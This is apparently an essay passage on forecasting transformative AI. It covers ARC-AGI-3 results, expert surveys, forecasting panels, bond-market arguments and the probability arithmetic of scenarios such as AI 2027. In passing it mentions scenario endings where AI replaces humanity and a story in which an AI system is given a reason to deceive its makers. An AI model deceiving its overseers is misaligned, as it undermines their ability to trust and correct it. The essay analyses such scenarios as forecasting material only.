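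In March 2026, ARC Prize released the third version of its benchmark, which ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as a collection of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a sequence of moves. People can solve all the games, but the best models in May scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and identifies three common failures. The models recognized what a move did but inferred the wrong general rule from it, mistook the game for one from their training, or finished a level without learning how the game worked.

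Some of these failures probably did reflect a lack of understanding, but the test conditions also contributed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in its own products.

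ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a fairer test on which its model did better, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted its point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to software built for the benchmark but not to general settings that every customer can use.

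To measure how fast models are improving, a forecaster should compare results from the same harness. With the standard harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's earlier coverage had compared 7.8% with 99.9%. To judge what a customer could get done with Astra, the 99.9% score is more relevant. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and by that criterion Astra still falls short.

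The gap between a model and people also depends on which human score is used. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person would score 100%, because the score also depends on how many moves a player takes. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with its memory features on was about 10 points behind the average tester, though it was more than 60 points behind a perfect score.

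ARC Prize also misjudged which part of the gap between AI and people would last. It expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. But with the memory features, Astra took fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

They nevertheless decline to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals and never involve chance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Nobody has shown that an AI system that masters such games can also run a laboratory, or that it must master them to do so.

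### Four abilities that sceptics find missing

Some sceptics expect AI to keep passing tests while still lacking deeper abilities. One forum post from October 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. Another lists six research problems that must be solved to reach AGI, and its author believes language models have made no progress on them.

If each of six obstacles has a 30% chance of disappearing by 2032, and they are independent, the chance that all of them disappear is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But they are hardly independent. A method that let models learn from a few examples would probably also help them deal with new situations and make fewer mistakes. If a single discovery would solve all six problems, the chance is 30%. A commenter who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI made the related objection that language models went from a few obscure papers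 to passing doctoral-level exams in seven years, which would have sounded absurd in 2018. The poster replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, but it supports a forecast of "probably not" much better than one of 0.1%.

**Learning after deployment.** A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what a user teaches it in one conversation is lost in the next unless a program saves it as text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero partly for this reason. Saved notes and summaries can work around the problem. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled without any change to the model. In July, before Astra, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that the low scores would matter little once models had better memory.

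But a game is much shorter than a career. An accountant who has spent three years with a client knows many things that nobody has written down, and might not be able to put them into words. To find out whether notes are enough for that kind of work, researchers could give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improves. Until someone does, a forecaster can't assume that the workaround will extend to a career.

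People learn from far fewer examples than AI does. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned the video game *StarCraft II* from 971,000 games between people, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A company that has the data can afford this training because it pays once and every copy of the system then has the skill. So the weakness may mainly delay the automation of work that few people do and nobody records, and hardly delay the automation of work that millions of people do on computers.

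A system that learned slowly in training can still learn quickly afterwards. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of data, but then needed fewer moves than people to master a game it had not seen. Other researchers are trying to reduce the amount of training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trained on only about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC-AGI, slightly more than o3 on its lowest setting, but 7% on the second. ARC Prize gave an award to another tiny model with similar scores, about 45% and 8%. Models can therefore learn from little data, but the scores above 90% came from models trained on a great deal of it.

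In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the usual reasons: people have bodies, curiosity and needs, and they learn by acting on the world instead of predicting the next word. LeCun and Browning's claim may well be true and still have little bearing on when transformative AI arrives, because it applies only to systems trained on language alone. Companies now train their leading models on images and sound as well, and reward them for completing tasks.

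The same essay quotes a more troubling remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He has no obvious reason to understate their abilities. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence that the problem has shrunk, at least for self-contained puzzles. It is weaker evidence about medicine or management, where the rules can change and there is no clear signal that a task is complete.

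Self-driving cars are the best test of whether AI needs to generalise as well as people do. People who think AI can work around this need point to Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver and, according to the company's published data, crash less often than people do. Waymo made the problem easier by restricting the cars to areas it knows well. The October 2025 post replies that a low crash rate is not enough, since a parked car is also safe, and that many engineers and remote staff support each service. Restricting the task let AI do real work years before it could drive everywhere, but it also slowed the spread of the cars. Workarounds like this one support a forecast of useful automation much more than a forecast that AI will soon do nearly all jobs.

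**Reliability.** Small differences in error rates matter a great deal in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% it completes 90%. Developers can get the same improvement without making the model itself more accurate if a separate check catches nine mistakes out of ten and the system then repairs them. Such checks are easy for software, where a program can run the tests, and hard for a legal strategy that may fail in court two years later.

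Checking a system's answers is also easier if it signals when they might be wrong. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. The paper takes this as a sign that similar answers can come from very different processes. The difference in confidence is useful to forecasters because it shows up in behaviour, so researchers can measure overconfidence in each new model and see whether it is declining.

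A model with higher scores is not necessarily easier to work with. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he mostly kept using a rival model. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that reliability can fall as intelligence rises.

### Whether general intelligence has to be humanlike

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they think such intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They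 judge that leading language models have reached the first two, and point out that hardly any people reach the third.

Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The paper answers several objections about missing abilities in the same way. A chess master who took ten years to become good plays as well as one who took one year. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence does not require control of a body. An oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent, even if it never set itself a goal.

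Philosophers who discussed the comment in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found some of these answers too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but then dismiss control of the body, a human ability, as an anthropocentric requirement. Will Conner found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and objected that Chen and colleagues argue too little against this. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two terms meant the same.

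If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI in their sense existed by February 2026, when AI had not changed the economy on anything like the scale of the industrial revolution. A forecaster could accept their argument and still expect transformative AI in 2060, because a system can be generally intelligent but unable to do most jobs without help. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger suggest one reason for such a delay in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), where they argue that human intelligence is social and collective. If so, matching one educated adult falls well short of matching the laboratories, firms and universities that produce new technology.

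Other critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that we are entitled to draw different conclusions from the same answers when we know that one set came from a person and the other from a machine built to produce such answers.

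This argument is persuasive about intelligence, but it has a weakness when applied to dates, because Maudlin's table could do a great deal of office work. The table matters to a forecaster because, like the memorised sums, it would fail on anything it did not contain, and researchers can look for such failures.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci's objection doesn't lead to a test of this kind. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) had already argued, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, that the general claim that models are "just next-token predictors" needs more justification. We can know what engineers trained a network to do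 without knowing what calculations it learned to do it. Vannacci's explanation is also meant to cover whatever a language model does, so it fits a model that automates scientific research next year as well as one that never does.

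## Weighing expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets

Few people can judge whether present methods will let AI learn on the job or choose good experiments, so most rely partly on someone else's forecast. That forecast is evidence if the forecaster has information the reader lacks, or is better at turning the same information into probabilities. A forecast copied from a source the reader has already counted adds nothing.

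Forecasters can easily miss that one source copies another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question about the risk of human extinction from AI, and warned that their answers probably echo published polls of experts. The same problem would arise with dates, so a forecaster who averaged a poll of researchers with a chatbot's answer would probably be counting the researchers twice.

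Experts also influence each other, which limits what a large survey can achieve. Suppose each respondent's date is typically wrong by 20 years, and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *c*. The typical error of an average of *n* dates is then

20 × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*) years.

If the 1,714 respondents were independent, the error would be about six months. With a correlation of only 0.25 between their errors, it would be ten years, and a million more respondents would barely reduce it. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues give too much weight to the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models when they treat these as independent methods. Everyone involved saw the same new AI models and read much the same commentary on them.

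### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which drew 352 replies, a 21% response rate. AI Impacts ran the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The table gives the years in which the averaged forecasts reach 50%.

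| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts in the last two columns should be close together, because both questions set the same standard and occupations consist of tasks. In 2023 they were 69 years apart.

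Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have overlooked the instruction to disregard adoption.

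A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these forecasts of 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

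The change between surveys is more reliable than the date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 29 and 46 years for the same two groups a year earlier, so both estimates fell by 12 years. The shift was the same under both wordings, so wording can't explain it. But it is hard to tell what the researchers had learned. Both surveys also included questions about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven of them moving later.

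How the answers are combined also affects the date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to choose which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to merge the curves. Such choices can move the date by decades. A 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, asked when a single broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because a few respondents gave extremely late dates.

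### Which experts answer

Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences, which complicates any comparison with older surveys. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, so they seem to have reached the current figure a decade early. But Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The two groups of specialists in Walsh's survey gave medians of 2061 and 2065, while readers of a news article about a poker-playing program gave 2039.

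A low response rate raises a similar worry, since people who expect dramatic change may be more eager to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this sort of complaint about the 2023 survey, which 15% of those contacted took. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that AI Impacts paid participants. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else.

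Her reply mostly concerns risk. For dates, the one substantial bias that AI Impacts measured probably made the forecast slightly later. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. The 2024 survey also probably underrepresents staff at AI companies, who have seen the most advanced models, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. No respondent had seen any model released after December 2024.

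Newer polls are small and use looser definitions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such AI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental discovery. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have said this while also saying that such AI already existed or would within five years. They may expect the discovery very soon, or they may not have compared their two answers.

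### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes "superforecasters", who earned the title through accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

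In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as the professionals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

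The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. Including it, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. AI Impacts' respondents had given a date of 2042 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. A consistent forecaster could not expect the harder achievement 15 years sooner, so the gap must come from differences in the people, the wording or the way the surveys combined their answers.

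Another question in the same survey is closer to transformative AI. It used a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. Their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both can be right, because AI might transform society while falling short of the best professionals in some office jobs. A forecaster of transformative AI should therefore not simply use the panel's AGI date.

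Answers to questions about what panelists will agree on have been misreported as probabilities before. In the panel's first round, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of that scenario. But if every panelist were certain that AI would progress moderately and expected 23% of the panel to call the result rapid, the average answer would be 23% even though nobody gave rapid progress any chance. After criticism on a forum, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

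Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, shows much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. The second adds a harder Turing test, a coding test and the assembly of a model car. A system could manage all of these difficult tasks without being able to do an accountant's job. The definitions alone could account for much of the difference between 2032 and 2057.

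### Past predictions of AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction date. If someone would say "in about 20 years" whether or not AI was close, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's forecast.

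Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, but in 2016 Grace discovered that they had misread their spreadsheet, mistaking a column about how people arrived at their predictions for one about who was an expert. They accepted the correction. Because of this error, the best-known evidence that expertise is worthless in forecasting AI does not establish that it is. Critics still cite the finding. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres using a 2012 result of this kind against the AI Impacts survey.

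Not all early predictions were too optimistic. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most of them correctly predicted that something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments over several months, with incentives to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Those figures concern risk rather than timing, but they suggest that longer discussion may not lead experts to agree on a date for transformative AI. The participants had heard each other's evidence, so much of the remaining gap probably came from different starting probabilities and views of which arguments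 to trust.

Some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how well AI would score by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that models achieved, and superforecasters had assigned even lower ones. Outcomes with a 25% chance are not rare, and scores on all three tests rose for partly the same reasons, so these results count as little more than one surprise. There was another surprise in a separate study by the institute, in which most biosecurity experts expected AI to reach a critical threshold no earlier than 2030. AI crossed it in early 2025.

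The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's average since 2019, but newer data already suggested doublings every three to four months.

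The experts were even more cautious about the next few years. They gave even odds that an 80% horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

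### From months to decades

A forecaster could reasonably respond by moving the panel's dates for test scores earlier. It is much less clear that they should do the same for AGI as the panel defines it, because scores can rise quickly while AI remains unable to do whole jobs, and the experts' forecasts about jobs may have been right.

Superforecasters' record is also a limited guide. They did well for several years running, which is good evidence of skill, but their questions were mostly about events in the following months. People who predict elections and ceasefires can learn from frequent feedback, but nobody has received feedback on dozens of forecasts that each took 30 years to resolve.

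Expecting things to stay roughly as they are works well for most questions about the next six months, but it can cause large errors over decades when a quantity grows exponentially. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven, the forecast is less than one doubling too low after eight months, which many people would call good. After five years it is more than six doublings too low, or wrong by a factor of about 86. The opposite mistake, assuming that a fast trend will never slow, is just as hard to detect in the first few months.

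A good short-term record is still some reason to trust one forecaster over another, especially about the next year or two. For forecasts about dates around 2050, it should count for much less than the forecaster's reasons.

### People with private information and something to gain

Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some leaders of the largest AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. The median expert on the institute's panel expects far slower progress. The leaders can see unreleased models and internal research results that almost nobody else can. They also need to attract investors and staff, which is easier if AGI seems close.

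Suppose a chief executive would announce "AGI within four years" with 90% probability if it were true and 70% probability if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the announcement raises a forecast from 20% to 24%. If the executive did not announce this, the ratio would be one third, and the forecast would fall from 20% to 8%. An executive who postpones a predicted date, and has to explain this to investors, therefore deserves more attention than one who repeats a short timeline.

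Outsiders can do better with access to the private information itself, but the company decides how much they may publish. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the important evidence from METR's November report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. Readers who trust METR can still learn a lot from its conclusions, but other readers have little else to go on.

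The same article collects alarmed statements from the following weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group had just moved its dates forward, wrote that an intelligence explosion now seemed to be coming in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

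These three people are well informed, but a forecaster should not count their views as three independent pieces of evidence. The most influential new evidence was METR's report, and Cotra works at METR. She is also married to Christiano, and Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about extreme risks as a small world. Cotra said that the debate most urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence. Once a forecaster has taken METR's measurements into account, the alarm those measurements caused adds fairly little evidence.

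### Investment as a forecast

Companies also reveal their expectations by what they buy. Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as one of the more informative signals because it consists of informed bets by people who lose money if they are wrong. That makes it harder to fake than a statement in an interview. But an investment shows only that the company expects to profit from it, and it might be profitable for several reasons.

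Suppose a company can build data centres for $100 billion. The data centres will earn $80 billion from ordinary AI services whatever happens, and another $400 billion if AGI arrives while the chips are still useful. The investment pays off if the chance of that is above 5%. An outsider who sees the company build can therefore infer only that the company puts the chance above 5%, not that it thinks AGI is likely.

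Now suppose a rival will build anyway, and the company would lose $30 billion of its existing business if it fell behind. Building then brings in $80 billion and saves $30 billion, so it pays even if the chance of AGI is zero. A company in this position would spend the same whether its managers expected AGI next year or never. Fear of rivals can also make the whole industry spend more than its members would choose if they decided together.

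To learn when AGI might arrive, a forecaster would need to look at investments that make sense only if it comes soon. A good example would be a company giving up profitable products to put all its computing power into automated research. Chips that wear out in a few years are a poor example, since they can earn money from ordinary services in the meantime.

### The argument from interest rates

Bond markets offer a forecast from people who mostly don't work in AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, well before it arrives. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have less reason too. Borrowers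 must then offer more to attract their money. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A yearly risk of death adds to *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, certain growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%.

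Nobody is certain that AI will transform the world, so it is more useful to calculate with a probability. Suppose a bond's owner would have no use for the money if the transformation came before the bond was repaid, because everyone would be either rich or dead. An investor who gives this a probability *p* will pay only 1 − *p* times the usual price, which raises the bond's yearly return over *T* years by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

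| Chance of transformation before repayment | Extra yearly return, 10-year bond | Extra yearly return, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

When Chow and his co-authors wrote, long-term real interest rates in the United States were about 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The table supports them against the view that investors gave it even odds within ten years. It is much weaker evidence that investors did not give it a 10% chance within 30 years, because that would add at most 0.4 percentage points to rates. Government borrowing, central banks and an ageing population can easily move rates by more than that.

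Critics mostly accept that investors weren't expecting a transformation, but they doubt that this is useful evidence, because most people who trade bonds may never have thought seriously about AI. Chow and his co-authors answer that someone who knows better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting on higher rates, and that such bets would push rates up. But the profit might arrive only when the investor was about to die or become rich anyway, and few funds can hold a losing position for ten years. This objection is weaker for investors who expect rates to rise long before AI changes the world, because they could sell early.

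Another objection is that expecting transformative AI might lower interest rates instead of raising them. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, to own some of the companies that benefit, and this extra saving would push rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, which treats all investors as one typical person, this means investors either expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. If worried workers were saving more, the same fall could mean that people had started to take AI more seriously.

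Heavy spending on data centres is also consistent with low yields on long-term government bonds. Investors may expect AI to be a large and profitable industry without expecting it to multiply the growth of the whole economy. In that case, they would buy shares in AI companies while still lending to governments for 30 years at a low rate.

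## Using scenarios and thought experiments

Surveys and bond yields may suggest when transformative AI will arrive, but a scenario describes how, often month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, whose website had almost a million visitors within weeks of publication. A scenario can lay out someone's reasons for a date so that other people can check them, but the story itself adds no evidence for the date beyond those reasons.

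### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it will probably not come true even though each step is likely given the ones before it. Adding detail cannot raise the probability, because the chance of two things both happening is never higher than the chance of either one (the conjunction rule).

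Forecasters mostly care about the ending, though, and several routes may lead to it. If five mutually exclusive scenarios end in transformative AI by 2030 and each has an 11% chance, the ending has at least a 55% chance. A scenario may also include steps that don't affect its ending. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals an American company's best model, but transformative AI could arrive just as soon without the theft. An ending is therefore at least as likely as any one scenario that leads to it, and may be much more likely.

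Yudkowsky has warned against the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People hesitate to give a stage a probability close to 100%, forget that getting through the early stages makes the later ones more likely, and overlook routes that skip a stage. One of his examples was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the next year.

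In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated the chance of the scenario's darkest ending, in which bioengineered creatures have replaced humanity by 2035. He supposed that the story depends on eight unlikely developments, gave each a 5% chance and, for simplicity, treated them as independent. The result is about 4 in 100 billion. But a company that had built reliable agents for AI research would be much more likely to make the next breakthrough. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.4%, about 100 million times higher. Even a correct figure for this ending would hardly help in forecasting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

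Marcus makes a stronger argument when he says that delays add up. In the story, each AI system helps to build the next, so one late step delays all the later ones. Suppose AI must pass through four steps in order, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. An author who gives every step its most likely length will write a two-year story. But the chance that all four steps take six months is only 13%, and the median for the whole sequence is five years.

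Surprising events cause a similar problem. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland discussed writing *AI 2027* and pointed out that an author who always chooses the most likely next event will produce a history that is too normal. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, that author will never include it, even though it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027.

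### Why detail makes a story more believable

Detail lowers a story's probability but often makes people believe it more. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension.

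The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high. The table gives average estimates (geometric means) for this question and two others. The forecasters answered the first two, and students at the University of British Columbia answered the third.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
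|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people overestimate the probability that a cause and its effect will both occur because they ask themselves how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and this higher number raises their estimate. In another experiment that supports this, they told students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. Only 29% made the mistake when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., so a connected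 story misleads people more than a list of separate facts does.

Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things he might have done by how likely they were. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. A scenario writer who gives an AI system a reason to deceive its makers adds this kind of detail.

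Some critics of this research think people misread the questions. When people are asked whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, they may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The forecasters in Istanbul could not have made that mistake, because each of them saw only one version. But we can't tell from their answers which group was closer to the truth. The first group may have estimated too low because it overlooked an invasion of Poland as a possible cause.

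A story can give readers a good reason to raise an outcome's probability if it reminds them of a route to that outcome they had missed, but the story itself remains less likely than the outcome. For example, someone who gives the invasion and the suspension together a 0.47% chance must give the suspension alone at least as much.

Often, though, people raise their estimates without learning of any new route. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Neither group had learned anything about the voters, so imagining a win must have shifted at least one group's estimate for no good reason.

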